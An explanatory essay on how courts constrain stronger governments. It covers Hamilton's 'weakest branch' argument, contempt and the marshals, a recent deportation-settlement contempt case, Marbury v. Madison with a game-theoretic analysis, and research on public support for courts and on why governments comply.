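# How courts constrain governments that are stronger than they are

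## What is judicial review, and why are courts called the weakest branch?

Judicial review is a court's power to decide whether a law or a government act is lawful, and to set it aside if it is not. When judges review a statute, they compare it with the constitution and refuse to apply it if the two conflict. When they review an executive act, such as a deportation or a freeze on grants, they usually ask whether officials stayed within the powers the legislature gave them and followed the required procedure, though they may also ask whether the officials violated the constitution. The US Supreme Court claimed the power to strike down statutes in *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803. To review executive acts, US federal judges rely heavily on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets them set aside unlawful agency action and compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld.

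Courts usually depend more on others' obedience when they review executive acts than when they review statutes. If a prosecutor charges someone under a statute that judges think void, the judges can dismiss the case, and the statute fails without anyone else having to act. A court that rules against an executive act normally needs someone in the executive to stop doing something or, harder still, to start. Parrillo (2018), in *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, a study of what federal agencies do after they lose in court, found that trouble with compliance was most common when a judge had ordered an agency to act.

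### Hamilton's argument

Courts have been called the weakest branch since the campaign to ratify the US Constitution. When opponents objected to giving federal judges their posts for life, Alexander Hamilton (1788) replied in *The Federalist 78* that the executive controls armed force, while the legislature controls public money and writes the rules. The courts, he wrote, have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and they need the executive's help even to make their judgments effective.

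Hamilton meant this as reassurance. He argued that the judiciary was too weak to attack the other two branches successfully, so the public had little to fear from it as long as it stayed separate from them. He was more worried that the stronger branches would overpower or frighten the judges, and he thought life tenure was the best protection against that.

The essay then gives these weak judges the task of deciding when a legislature has exceeded its authority. Hamilton reasons that a legislature holds only the authority that the people delegated to it in the constitution. An act that goes beyond that authority is void, since otherwise the deputy would be greater than the principal. He considers the legislature a poor judge of its own limits, while courts already interpret laws and must prefer the higher one when two conflict. Hamilton rejects the complaint that this sets judges above legislators,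 arguing that it sets the people above both. He also addresses the complaint that judges might pass off their own wishes as the constitution's meaning. He replies that they could do the same with any statute, so the objection, if it proved anything, would prove that there should be no separate judges at all.

Hamilton's argument is a coherent account of why courts pose little danger, but it explains much less about why a president or a legislature would accept losing. He conceded that judges would need unusual courage to resist a legislature backed by a majority of the public, but he did not say what would happen after they did.

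### What a court needs from others

The inventory is still accurate. The President nominates federal judges, the Senate confirms them, and Congress approves the courts' budget. Congress also has wide power over the courts' jurisdiction, meaning which cases they may hear. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025), a briefing for legislators, lists cutting that jurisdiction among the options open to a Congress that sides with the executive against a court. The courts' buildings are controlled by an executive agency, the General Services Administration. In February 2026 the courts' chief administrator, Robert Conrad (2026), asked Congress to give the courts that authority. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Ask Congress for Power Over Courthouses in 'Crisis'* (2026) reports the judiciary's complaint that the agency had left courthouses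 in "crisis".

The US marshals, who would have to arrest a defiant official, answer to both the courts and the executive branch. The U.S. Code requires them to execute all lawful court orders (*Powers and duties*, 2020). But they are a bureau of the Justice Department, under the authority of the Attorney General and with a director whom the President appoints (Department of Justice, *United States Marshals Service*). They also guard the judges. In May 2025 members of Congress proposed moving them into the judicial branch. One supporter, Representative Eric Swalwell, objected that judges currently depend for their personal safety on the executive branch, whose cases they often hear (OPB, 2025).

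Parrillo thinks people exaggerate this problem. The President can fire the leaders of the Marshals Service, but ordinary deputies have legal protection against dismissal without cause, and the study found no hint in the post-Civil War contempt cases it covers that a president might call off the marshals. The study dates from 2018, however, and its evidence comes from presidents who had not tried to do so.

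### The tools

A lawsuit against the government usually asks for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A temporary restraining order is a short emergency injunction, a preliminary injunction lasts while the case runs, and a permanent injunction follows the final decision. A court can also stay, or pause, a regulation while judges examine it. A higher court can stay a lower court's order during an appeal, in which the loser asks the higher court to reverse the decision. Without a stay, the loser must obey the order while appealing, even if it later turns out to be wrong.

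Contempt is a court's finding that someone disobeyed its order. Civil contempt is meant either to make the person comply, through fines or jail that end once they do, or to compensate whoever the disobedience hurt. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. Courts can use contempt to enforce only injunctions. If a judge merely declares a policy unlawful and the agency continues it, the challenger must return to court and ask for an injunction.

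Courts depend on the executive at some point to enforce both criminal and civil contempt. For criminal contempt, the judge must normally ask a government lawyer to prosecute and can appoint a private lawyer only if the government declines. If the defendant is convicted, the President can issue a pardon. The President can't pardon civil contempt, but the court still needs marshals, who work for the executive branch, to jail anyone.

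In practice, courts hardly ever punish federal officials for contempt. Parrillo found that litigants had started contempt proceedings against federal agencies or officials about once a week since around 1990, and identified some 80 cases, most of them after 1945, in which a judge found contempt. Judges tried to fine an agency 13 times, and higher courts or similar bodies blocked every fine except three tiny ones that nobody appealed. In four cases judges jailed an official or came close, and no official was held for more than a few hours. In one of these, in 1951, an appeals court was two days from imprisoning the Secretary of Commerce when the Supreme Court issued a series of stays. Yet the higher courts have carefully avoided ruling that such penalties are unavailable, and seem to prefer keeping the unused threat to settling the question.

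David Noll (2025), in *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive*, argues that courts have more powers than this record suggests. Judges can fine officials personally, strip them of immunity, and seek professional penalties against government lawyers. If the marshals refused to act, judges could appoint their own deputies, so courts do not depend entirely on the marshals. Still, a few court-appointed deputies could not force their way into a department determined to keep them out. They would be more useful for making it obvious who was breaking the law. The law professors Trevor Morrison and Richard Pildes say that defiance takes a series of decisions, with each further step requiring more officials to break the law, according to the ABA Journal's *Could courts run out of options if federal officials defy court orders?*

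### One order, from filing to enforcement

In 2019, young asylum seekers who had arrived in the United States as unaccompanied children sued the Department of Homeland Security over a policy that restricted their claims. The two sides settled, and on November 25, 2024, Stephanie Gallagher, a federal judge in Maryland, approved the settlement, which made it a court order. Under the order, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations, could not deport members of the group until another agency in the department had decided their asylum applications. ICE also had to put an alert in its records for each member it knew of.

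Less than four months later, on March 13, 2025, the lawyer for Cristian, a 20-year-old Venezuelan, told ICE officials that Cristian belonged to the group and sent them a link to the settlement. They deported him to El Salvador two days later, according to *J.O.P. v. Dept of Homeland Security* (2025), one of Gallagher's opinions in the case. The government argued that the settlement did not cover deportations under the Alien Enemies Act, an old wartime law. Gallagher disagreed, and on April 23 she ordered officials to facilitate Cristian's return and not to deport anyone else in the group.

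The deportations continued. By late June 2026 the government had reported removing 54 confirmed class members and 53 possible ones. It had not announced that it would defy the settlement, and its lawyers admitted that removing confirmed members violated it. Gallagher's July 2026 opinion, *J.O.P. v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), describes how the removals happened. One ICE officer had "missed" the alert on a man's file, and another could not recall whether anybody had looked for one. The official whose team entered the alerts knew of no written guidance on how to do it. Asylum staff discovered several of the removals only when they were preparing to interview the applicants. Establishing even these facts took three days of testimony, partly because some government witnesses could not answer questions about the subjects they were there to explain.

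Gallagher found the agencies in civil contempt but imposed no penalty. Under other powers, she ordered ICE to check its records before each removal and to send its staff written instructions. She also ordered the government to search every two weeks for people it had already wrongly deported. She decided she had no authority to require training for tens of thousands of employees.

The government deported a 19-year-old known as E.L.A. twice. After the first deportation, he flew back on August 7 and was detained, but officials deported him again weeks later, according to ABC News' *Judge finds Trump administration in contempt for twice deporting asylum-seeker* (2026). *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the government learned of the second deportation from an email from opposing lawyers and blamed "communication errors". On September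 25, Judge Gallagher found the government in contempt a second time and ordered it to bring E.L.A. back.

Strikingly little of this involved the sword or the purse. The order failed in databases and among individual officers, and the judge needed more than a year to find out why. Parrillo (2019), working from the dockets of similar cases, calls access to information the central problem because a judge often cannot tell why an agency is falling short or whether it could do better.

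Courts can have more success enforcing smaller orders. In February 2026, a man held by immigration authorities petitioned a federal court in Minnesota for release. The government missed its three-day deadline to reply, and Judge Laura Provinzino (2026) ordered his release and the return of his property. After a dispute over compliance, she held a government lawyer in contempt. By February 20, the lawyer had done what was needed to lift the contempt finding and owed no fine. The case involved one petitioner, and the court could put pressure on one named person.

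### Ways of not obeying

A party complies with a court order when it does what the order requires of it. The clearest form of noncompliance is open defiance, in which the party refuses and says so. During the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln's administration claimed a right to disregard court orders that conflicted with the President's view of the law, though historians dispute whether it defied the order in the best-known case. Parrillo found no example in the literature of a president openly defying a federal court after 1865.

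Evasion is much more common. It means avoiding an order's effect without refusing to obey it, and the simplest way is to delay. One judge needed six years of revised orders to make the health department send Medicare patients clearer notices when it denied them benefits. Judges find delay hard to condemn because agencies often really are short of staff or money, and rushed work can do harm too.

A government can also read an order narrowly. In the Maryland case, it argued that the settlement protected only "identified" members, so deporting someone its own lists marked as a *potential* member did not breach it. Gallagher answered that this would let officials "err on the side of noncompliance". But she accepted another narrow reading, that the settlement did not cover people who had formally chosen to leave, and so refused to order one man's return. Lawyers are supposed to read orders closely,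 and a judge may have to decide afterwards which readings were evasions.

Officials can also withdraw a policy that lost in court and reissue it on another legal basis. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a judge blocked the Interior Department's freeze on deepwater drilling. The department rescinded it and issued a new freeze with much the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed because the injunction's words covered only the original freeze. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Jewell*, the Cato Institute sided with the challengers and warned that governments could now rename a blocked policy and keep enforcing it. The worry is reasonable, but agencies that lose because they gave bad reasons are generally free to try again with better ones, so a second attempt is not in itself evasion.

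### Whose reading of the constitution binds?

A government can also resist a ruling by carrying out the judgment for the person who sued but continuing to treat everyone else as before. Lawyers call this nonacquiescence, and people disagree about whether it is disobedience. Several federal agencies practise it regularly, and Parrillo says it has a substantial claim to be legitimate.

Officials' obedience to courts can rest on two separate duties. The first is the duty to obey a judgment in one's own case, sometimes called judgment supremacy, which almost everyone accepts. The main dissenter among scholars, Michael Stokes Paulsen, argues that the executive's power to carry out judgments includes a power to decline to do so, and he admitted in 1993 that he was essentially alone in that view. The second, called judicial supremacy, is the supposed duty of every official to treat the Supreme Court's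 reading of the constitution as binding in all future cases. The rival view, that each branch interprets the constitution for itself, is called departmentalism.

Lincoln made the departmentalist case in 1861 with *Dred Scott* in mind. In that decision, the Supreme Court had held that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery from the territories. Lincoln accepted that the ruling bound the parties, but argued that the people would no longer govern themselves if a single lawsuit could settle national policy permanently. Every official swears an oath to the constitution rather than to the Court's opinions. On this view, a branch that thinks the Court is wrong should be free to pass new laws, veto bills and appoint judges accordingly, giving the Court a chance to reconsider.

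In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), the Supreme Court held that its reading of the constitution bound Arkansas officials, who had resisted school desegregation partly on the ground that they had not been parties to the original case. The practical argument for this is strong. If a ruling protected only the people who sued, a government could keep applying an unconstitutional rule to everyone without a lawyer, while losing to the others one case at a time. The constitution would also settle very little if officials could read it differently from the courts.

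Supporters of judicial supremacy and departmentalists, who think officials need not follow the Court's interpretation beyond the case it decided, can both quote Hamilton. He called interpretation the "proper and peculiar province of the courts" but also denied that judicial review made judges superior to the legislature. The disagreement probably depends on whether one is more afraid of a wrong ruling that nobody may contest or a right one that officials apply only to those who sue. Departmentalism looks most attractive after a decision like *Dred Scott* and least attractive when officials resist one like *Brown*, as they did in Little Rock. In either situation, a court is much worse off if officials won't enforce its judgments even for the winning party than if they only reject its interpretation in other cases.

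## How did the US Supreme Court gain the power to strike down laws without a fight it would lose?

In December 1801, William Marbury asked the Supreme Court to order James Madison, the Secretary of State, to hand over a document proving that Marbury was a justice of the peace. Madison worked for President Thomas Jefferson, who despised Chief Justice John Marshall and whose party controlled Congress. Marbury had a good legal case, but the Court had no plausible way to make Madison obey.

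### The late appointments and the cancelled term

President John Adams's Federalist party lost both the presidency and Congress in the elections of 1800, and it used its last weeks in office to fill the courts. Adams appointed Marshall, who was then his Secretary of State, as Chief Justice. Congress passed the Judiciary Act of 1801, which created new circuit courts with sixteen judges of their own and freed the Supreme Court justices from "riding circuit", or travelling long distances on horseback to hear cases around the country. A separate law let Adams appoint justices of the peace for the District of Columbia. He signed their commissions, the documents certifying the appointments, just before he left office.

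Marshall, who was still running the State Department, did not get all the commissions delivered. His brother James said in a sworn statement in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) that he collected about a dozen but returned several because he could not conveniently carry them. Jefferson found the remaining commissions on a table at the State Department and forbade anyone to deliver them. Marbury and three others then went directly to the Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, an order compelling an official to perform a legal duty.

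The Court told Madison to explain why it should not issue the writ. He did not reply, and the administration sent no one to argue its side. Marbury's lawyer, Charles Lee, had as much trouble establishing basic facts as the judge in the Maryland deportation case would have two centuries later. The Senate refused to release its records. Two State Department clerks objected to being sworn in, and one then could not remember whether he had seen the commissions. Attorney General Levi Lincoln, who had been acting Secretary of State at the time, asked for the questions in writing and a night to consider them. He then declined to say what had happened to the commissions.

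In March 1802 Congress repealed the Judiciary Act of 1801, abolishing the sixteen judgeships the act had created and sending the justices back to riding circuit. In April it changed the Court's calendar so that the justices, who had last met in December 1801, could not meet again until February 1803. Knight and Epstein (1996) report in *On the Struggle for Judicial Supremacy* that Jefferson wanted the delay because he feared the Court would strike down the repeal. His ally James Monroe warned him that the delay would look like a lack of confidence in the repeal and might itself be unconstitutional.

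These are early examples of court curbing, in which politicians try or threaten to weaken a court. Marshall privately doubted that the justices could lawfully resume circuit duty, and wrote to ask the others whether they should refuse. All but Samuel Chase thought refusing was too dangerous, so the justices resumed it. A few days before the Court heard Marbury's case, Jefferson sent Congress evidence against John Pickering, a Federalist judge who was mentally ill and an alcoholic, and asked it to remove him.

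### Marshall's three questions

Marshall gave the Court's unanimous opinion on February 24, 1803. He first decided that Marbury had a right to the commission. The appointment was complete once Adams had signed the commission and the Secretary of State had sealed it, and the law gave Marbury a five-year term that no president could cut short. Marshall considered delivery a clerical matter, reasoning that if a man needed the original paper to hold his office, he could lose the office through a fire or a theft.

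Marshall then asked whether the law offered Marbury a remedy. He reasoned that courts can't examine acts that the constitution leaves to the President's discretion, such as choosing whom to nominate. But if the law imposes a specific duty on an official and someone's rights depend on it, that person can sue, however senior the official is. Madison had therefore broken the law by keeping the commission.

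The remaining question was whether the Supreme Court could issue the writ. Marshall agreed that mandamus was the correct remedy and that Madison was a proper person to receive it. But Marbury had started his case in the Supreme Court instead of appealing from a lower court. The constitution gives the Court original jurisdiction, the power to hear a case first, only when the case affects foreign envoys or a state is a party. Section 13 of the Judiciary Act of 1789 authorised the Court to issue writs of mandamus to federal officials. Marshall read this as an attempt to enlarge the Court's original jurisdiction, which Congress had no power to do. He held that section 13 was void to that extent, using reasoning much like Hamilton's in *The Federalist 78*, and dismissed Marbury's request.

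The Court had told Jefferson's administration that it was breaking the law, but the administration had won the case, so there was no order for Madison to disobey. The Court's new precedent for judicial review was just as hard to resist, because Marshall had used it to refuse a power that Congress had offered the Court. That ruling took effect without anyone else having to act.

Marshall could have written a much narrower opinion. Judges normally settle jurisdiction first, and if he had done so, he would have had no reason to discuss Marbury's rights. Jefferson was still complaining about this "gratuitous interference" in 1822. Marshall could also have avoided striking down section 13. Its words about mandamus come straight after a grant of appellate jurisdiction, so he could have read them as applying only to appeals. Marbury would have lost either way. Marshall twice chose the bolder route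 to a harmless result, which is probably the best evidence in the opinion itself that he planned it.

### The repeal and the Chase trial

Jefferson cared much more about the repeal of the 1801 act, which the Court considered six days later in *Stuart v. Laird* (1803). John Laird had won a judgment in one of the new circuit courts. After the repeal, his case moved to a court where Marshall was sitting, and Marshall rejected Stuart's argument that the move was invalid. On appeal, Lee, who had also represented Marbury, argued that Congress had unconstitutionally removed sixteen judges who were entitled to keep their posts during good behaviour. He added that Supreme Court justices could not sit as circuit judges without separate commissions.

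Marshall took no part because he had decided the case in the lower court. Justice William Paterson's opinion held that Congress could move a case from one lower court to another. It also upheld circuit riding, because the justices had done it for years without objection and this practice had settled what the constitution meant. Paterson did not discuss whether Congress could abolish the judges' posts, so the Court let the repeal take full effect without ruling on whether it was constitutional. Leonard Levy, in *Stuart v. Laird 1 Cranch 299 (1803)*, writes that Marshall believed the repeal was unconstitutional.

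The two decisions seem inconsistent. Section 13 and circuit riding both dated from 1789. Long practice was enough to save circuit riding but not section 13, even though Lee had pointed to earlier mandamus cases in which nobody had questioned the Court's power. A lawyer can distinguish the two cases, but the difference is easier to explain by what the Court stood to lose from each ruling.

Congress continued to pursue Federalist judges. The Senate removed Pickering on March 12, 1804, and the House impeached Justice Chase the same day. One of the eight charges against Chase was that he had attacked the repeal in a speech to a Maryland grand jury, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Samuel Chase Impeached*. Most of the others concerned his conduct of political trials. Marshall was alarmed enough to suggest, in a letter to Chase, that the legislature should be able to reverse legal opinions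 it thought unsound instead of impeaching the judges who gave them. That would have surrendered most of the power he had claimed for the Court in *Marbury*.

Jefferson's party, the Republicans, held 25 of the 34 Senate seats, and conviction needed 23 votes. According to the U.S. Senate's *Impeachment Trial of Justice Samuel Chase, 1804-05*, at least six Republicans voted with the nine Federalists on every charge, and Chase kept his post. A majority voted to convict on three of the charges, but each vote was well below two-thirds. Some historians blame a badly run prosecution. Others think that several Republicans were not angry enough to convict because Marshall's Court had done so little to provoke them. If that is right, the Court's restraint in 1803 helped to save Chase.

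### Was it Marshall's best move?

Knight and Epstein tried to answer this with game theory, which models how people choose when the result also depends on someone else's choice. They scored every possible ending for both men:

- Marshall's score = 2R + 3J + A + I
- Jefferson's score = −3R ± J − 2A − I

R is +1 if the repeal fails and −1 if it stands. J is +1 if the Court establishes judicial review and −1 if it tries and fails. A is +1 if Federalists get the disputed posts and −1 if Republicans do. I is +1 if an attempt to impeach Marshall fails and −1 if it succeeds. Each variable is 0 if nothing changes. Knight and Epstein chose the weights to fit their reading of the history, which is that Marshall cared most about judicial review and Jefferson cared most about the repeal. Historians disagree about whether Jefferson wanted judicial review, so they solved the game twice, once with a plus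 sign before J in his score and once with a minus sign.

The players also need a belief about how likely Congress would be to remove Marshall if Jefferson asked. Suppose they put it at 80% and Jefferson favours judicial review. Working backwards from Jefferson's last move gives these results for some of Marshall's main options:

| Marshall's rulings | Jefferson's best reply | Marshall's score | Jefferson's score |
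|---|---|---|---|
| Deny the commission, strike down section 13, uphold the repeal | Accept | 0 | 6 |
| Deny the commission, strike down section 13, strike down the repeal | Impeach | −4.6 | 3.8 |
| Deny the commission, uphold section 13, uphold the repeal | Impeach | −3.6 | 5.6 |
| Order delivery, strike down section 13, uphold the repeal | Withhold the commission | 0 | 6 |

The top row shows what happened. Marshall's score falls sharply if he strikes down the repeal, so Knight and Epstein conclude that *Stuart*, not *Marbury*, saved him from impeachment. In the model, if Jefferson opposes judicial review and his position is strong, he impeaches Marshall whatever the Court does. Jefferson never impeached him, so they infer that Jefferson favoured judicial review and that Marshall knew it. That is a large conclusion to draw from weights they chose themselves, including the single point Jefferson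 loses for a failed impeachment.

The bottom row shows a bigger gap. Marshall scores zero whether he denies the commission or orders its delivery and Jefferson refuses, so open defiance leaves the Court no worse off in this model. Yet Marshall is usually thought to have been trying to avoid defiance. The model also omits the ruling that most people expected, in which he upheld section 13 and ordered Madison to deliver. It explains well why the Court accepted the repeal, but explains little about why Marshall avoided giving Madison an order. Knight and Epstein reject the idea of a brilliant manoeuvre and think judicial review emerged because it was "politically viable at the time".

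### How much did *Marbury* matter?

Republican newspapers were at first pleased with both rulings. Levy writes in *Marbury v. Madison 1 Cranch 137 (1803)* that the case later acquired "mythic status" and a reputation it did not deserve. By 1803, according to Levy, everyone accepted that an unconstitutional act was void but had not settled who should decide whether an act was unconstitutional. Marshall did not claim that the Court alone could decide. Teaching American History's *Marbury v. Madison* argues that such a claim would have been "political suicide", and that his reasoning left the other branches free to interpret the constitution too.

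Levy still treats *Marbury* as the first case in which the Court held an act of Congress unconstitutional. *Judicial Review of Congress Before the Civil War* (Whittington, 2009) disputes this. After reading roughly 9,000 Supreme Court cases from across the Court's history, Whittington found 62 between 1789 and 1861 in which the justices ruled on whether a federal law was constitutional. Five came before *Marbury*. In one of them, *United States v. Yale Todd* (1794), the Court apparently rejected a scheme that made judges assess veterans' pension claims for the Secretary of War to review. State and federal judges had also found statutes unconstitutional in more than thirty cases before 1803.

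The justices struck down or narrowed the law in 32% of the 62 cases, compared with 25% over the Court's whole history. The traditional account has only two such cases before the Civil War, *Marbury* and *Dred Scott*. Much of the difference arises because Whittington includes cases in which the justices left a statute standing but refused, on constitutional grounds, to apply it to the parties in the case. This seems reasonable, since the justices were still enforcing a constitutional limit on Congress, but such rulings were much easier for Congress to accept.

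Most of these cases had low stakes, and when an important policy such as the national bank reached the Court, the justices almost always upheld it. This evidence suggests that the Court gained its power gradually, through many rulings that nobody powerful had much reason to resist, and that *Marbury* was an example of this pattern rather than its origin.

Marbury v. Madison became famous as the founding case of judicial review later. In 1889 the Supreme Court's reporter marked the Court's centenary with a list of the statutes it had struck down, and scholars soon used the list to argue about the origins of judicial review. Jefferson had complained in 1822 that lawyers cited the case continually, but he was referring to what Marshall had said about delivering commissions rather than about judicial review.

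Courts elsewhere have also announced a large power in a case that the government won. In *Costa v. ENEL* (1964), an Italian shareholder refused to pay an electricity bill in protest at the nationalisation of the industry. The European Court of Justice left the nationalisation in place but held that European Community law overrides conflicting national law, although the founding treaty did not expressly say so. In *Bank Mizrahi* (1995), Israel's Supreme Court held that judges could strike down statutes that violated the country's Basic Laws, but upheld the one at issue, which gave debt relief to farming cooperatives. Neither government had an immediate reason to fight the ruling. This doesn't prove that the judges planned it this way, because they may simply have thought the government was right about the policy.

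### When the Court did give an order

Marshall's Court took a greater risk in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832). Georgia required non-Cherokees living on Cherokee land to hold a state licence. Samuel Worcester and other missionaries refused to apply, and a Georgia court sentenced them to four years' hard labour. Worcester and a colleague, Elizur Butler, turned down pardons so that they could appeal. The Supreme Court held that Georgia's law conflicted with the constitution, treaties and federal laws. It ordered the Georgia court to release the two men, but Georgia refused.

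Vladeck (2025), in *What Really Happened in Worcester v. Georgia?*, considers President Andrew Jackson's supposed reply, "John Marshall has made his decision, now let him enforce it," almost certainly apocryphal. Nobody recorded the remark at the time. The newspaper editor Horace Greeley published it in 1864, more than thirty years later, citing a man who had been in Congress at the time of the case. The remark would also have made little sense, because neither Jackson nor the federal government was a party to the case. The Court had addressed its order to a state court and never asked Jackson to do anything. Its term ended before it could respond to Georgia's refusal.

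Teaching American History's *Worcester v. Georgia* reports that Georgia and Jackson both ignored the ruling. Georgia openly defied the Court. The ruling did not order Jackson to do anything, but he plainly did not want to help. The Sutherland Institute, a think tank, quotes him as calling the decision "still born" because the Court could not enforce it.

Within months Jackson was confronting South Carolina, which claimed that a state could nullify federal law, and he had good reason to keep Georgia from joining it. Georgia's governor released Worcester and Butler in January 1833, after they dropped their case. The Cherokee gained nothing from the ruling, and in 1838 federal troops forced most of the remaining Cherokee off their land.

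## Why would a government obey a court that cannot force it?

Few governments that lose in court resist the ruling as Georgia did in Samuel Worcester's case. In 1952 Harry Truman gave back the steel mills he had seized, and in 1974 Richard Nixon handed over the White House tapes, although the judges could not force either president to comply.

Scholars have proposed four main explanations. Voters may punish a leader who defies a court they trust. A ruling may help people who already object to the government to resist it together. Politicians may want a strong court to protect them once they lose office. The officials who would have to defy the court on the government's behalf may refuse. Sceptics such as Robert Dahl and Gerald Rosenberg would add that courts seldom order a government to give up much that it badly wants to keep, but this doesn't explain why governments obey when a court does.

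### Voters who trust the court

People can dislike particular rulings and still be loyal to the court as an institution. Political scientists call this loyalty diffuse support, and they call satisfaction with a court's recent work specific support. *Supremely Polarizing* (Davis and Hitt 2026) takes the distinction from David Easton, who in 1965 described diffuse support as a durable loyalty to the political system.

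Pollsters measure specific support by asking whether people approve of how a court is doing its job. To measure diffuse support, they ask about drastic changes, such as abolishing a court that keeps making decisions most people dislike, or stopping it from hearing certain kinds of cases. Someone who thinks the court is doing badly but opposes both changes has low specific support and high diffuse support.

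If enough voters are loyal in this sense, a leader who ignores a ruling loses votes, even from people who liked the policy. A leader who foresees this will obey. Governments are therefore likely to obey trusted courts more often than distrusted ones. They are also likely to be more careful to obey when voters would probably notice defiance, which is the central condition in Georg Vanberg's model of courts and legislatures.

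*On the Legitimacy of National High Courts* (Gibson, Caldeira and Baird, 1998) compared public attitudes to high courts in 18 countries and found that the US Supreme Court was not the only one held in such high esteem. People tended to give their court credit for decisions they liked without marking it down for decisions they disliked, so a court could build loyalty even though every decision disappointed somebody. Satisfaction turned into loyalty more reliably for older courts, probably because they had had time to please one group after another. This last finding is indirect, because the surveys were essentially snapshots and the study used each court's age as a stand-in for the passage of time.

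This way of building loyalty works only if different groups take turns winning. Davis and Hitt think they no longer do in the United States. For decades Republicans and Democrats both backed the Supreme Court's authority, but in recent surveys Republicans consistently show more diffuse support than Democrats. Specific support has split too. In July 2026, the Marquette Law School Poll (2026) found that 74% of Republicans and 22% of Democrats approved of the Court's work.

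Davis and Hitt also report that people who believed in the rule of law in the abstract were more loyal to the Court, but people who objected to recent executive overreach were less loyal to it. The Americans most willing to punish a president who defies the Court may therefore be the ones who trust it least.

### What voters do about defiance

Most Americans say that presidents must obey court rulings. More than 75% of each partisan group said so in September 2025 (Marquette Law School Poll, 2025). In May 2026, 91% of Democrats, 69% of independents and 68% of Republicans agreed that the president should respect Supreme Court rulings (States United, *Americans Continue to Agree*, 2026).

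People are less sure that they would vote against an official for defying the Court. Verasight's *A slim majority of Americans would not vote for officials defying the Supreme Court* (2026) reports that 55% of adults were unlikely to vote to re-elect an official who had refused to follow a Supreme Court decision, and 9% were likely to. The others were neutral or unsure. The question was also easier than a real election choice, because nobody had to weigh the defiance against a candidate's party or policies.

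Experiments get closer to the real choice. In *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?*, Grossmann (2025) interviewed the political scientists Amanda Driscoll, Jay Krehbiel and Michael Nelson about experiments they ran during the pandemic in the United States, Germany, Poland and Hungary. The researchers described a government policy, such as a lockdown or a vaccine rushed out without the usual approval, and randomly varied whether the country's highest court had upheld it or struck it down. In both versions, the government went ahead with the policy.

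Americans and Germans were less willing to accept a policy if a court had struck it down. In Poland and Hungary, where governments had undermined the courts' independence, the ruling made no difference, even among the people most committed to the rule of law. It also made no difference to Americans who placed little value on the rule of law. To turn people against a policy, a court apparently needs both a reputation for independence and a public that cares about legality.

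Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson also varied the executive's party and found that party loyalty did not cancel the penalty. In early 2025 they returned to American respondents and asked about a real president, Donald Trump. But Democrats already disliked his policies so much that ignoring a court could not lower their opinion of him any further. Only Republicans could punish him for defiance by withdrawing support, and few of them objected.

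Other studies find that party loyalty can turn the penalty into a gain in support. In *Executives Strike Back*, Montgomery, Rogol and Fleming had people read about an executive from their own party who resented recent Supreme Court decisions and was threatening to ignore future ones. Support for the executive went up. This result may differ from the pandemic experiments because the executive was provoking a conflict with the Court, in which supporters could take a side.

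Driscoll and Nelson tested how voters react to court curbing. They found that it reduced the vote share of incumbents from both parties by a similar amount. This effect was smaller than that of party or policy, and it disappeared among the two-thirds of people with low or moderate regard for courts.

It also matters which party's judge made the decision. In Polarization Research Lab's *Partisan Animosity and America*, support for ignoring decisions by the other party's judges was usually around 15% or below in both parties until 2025, when it began to rise among Republicans. Democrats show this kind of loyalty too. In *Democratic Norms*, a Gallup study, Ritter and Lall asked partisans whether they would vote for candidates of their own party who broke various democratic norms. About 20% were generally willing, 35% generally unwilling, and the rest in between. Republicans were more tolerant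 in six of the eight scenarios, but Democrats were more tolerant of packing the Supreme Court.

Public support protects courts best against leaders who are already at risk of losing an election, because even a small penalty can decide a close race. A leader who would otherwise win by 52% to 48% would lose by 49.9% to 50.1% if 4% of their voters switched sides over a defied ruling. A leader heading for 58% could lose 13% of their voters to the other side and still win.

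Telling voters how common disobedience is needn't make them resigned to it, at least not straight away. In Colombia, Carlin, Castrellón and colleagues (2022) tracked how often officials failed to obey orders in cases brought under the *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights, and then told survey respondents the rate. Respondents found it highly unacceptable.

### A signal to resist together

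People can answer a survey alone without risk, but real resistance, such as a strike or a refusal to pay taxes, is dangerous for anyone who tries it alone. Barry Weingast (1997) models this problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*. In his model, a ruler can survive the anger of one group but not of several at once, so each group wants to resist only if the others will. People hold the ruler back by coordinating, each resisting because they expect the others to.

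As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a ruler abuses two groups, A and B. Each group loses 3 if the abuse stands. A group also loses 1 by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. The table shows what each group loses, with A's loss first.

| | B resists | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | 1, 1 | 4, 3 |
| **A stays silent** | 3, 4 | 3, 3 |

Joint resistance is stable because a group that fell silent while the other resisted would raise its own loss from 1 to 3. Joint silence is also stable, since a group that resisted alone would lose 4 instead of 3. Both groups would be better off resisting together, but they can stay silent for years even if they hate the ruler equally.

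A's choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B resisting. If A resists, it loses 1 if B joins in and 4 if B doesn't, an average loss of 4 − 3*p*. If A stays silent, it always loses 3. So A should resist if *p* is above one-third. If A puts *p* at 20%, it would lose 3.4 on average by resisting, so it stays silent. If something raises *p* to 50%, the average loss from resisting falls to 2.5 and A resists.

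A court ruling can raise *p*. The ruling has to be public, but it doesn't have to change anyone's opinion of the abuse or make resistance easier. If a judge wrote privately to each group, A would learn that the abuse was unlawful without learning that B knew it too. When the judge announces the ruling publicly, A knows that B has heard it, and knows that B knows A has heard it. The ruling also gives both groups the same answer about which abuses are bad enough to resist, which they might otherwise disagree about. A ruler who expects the groups to resist together obeys, so neither group has to resist.

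On this account, obedience should depend heavily on whether a ruling is clear and widely known, but many important rulings are not widely known. In the Marquette survey of July 2026, 40% of adults had heard a lot about the Supreme Court's decision on birthright citizenship. Only 20% had heard a lot about its decision on whether presidents can remove the heads of independent agencies, and 37% had heard nothing about it.

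Trial courts have an even harder time getting a government to obey. Nelson told Grossmann that he and his colleagues, who follow these cases professionally, could not keep track of all the trial-court rulings against the Trump administration in early 2025. A government may face less organised resistance when it is fighting dozens of cases at once than when it has lost a single famous one.

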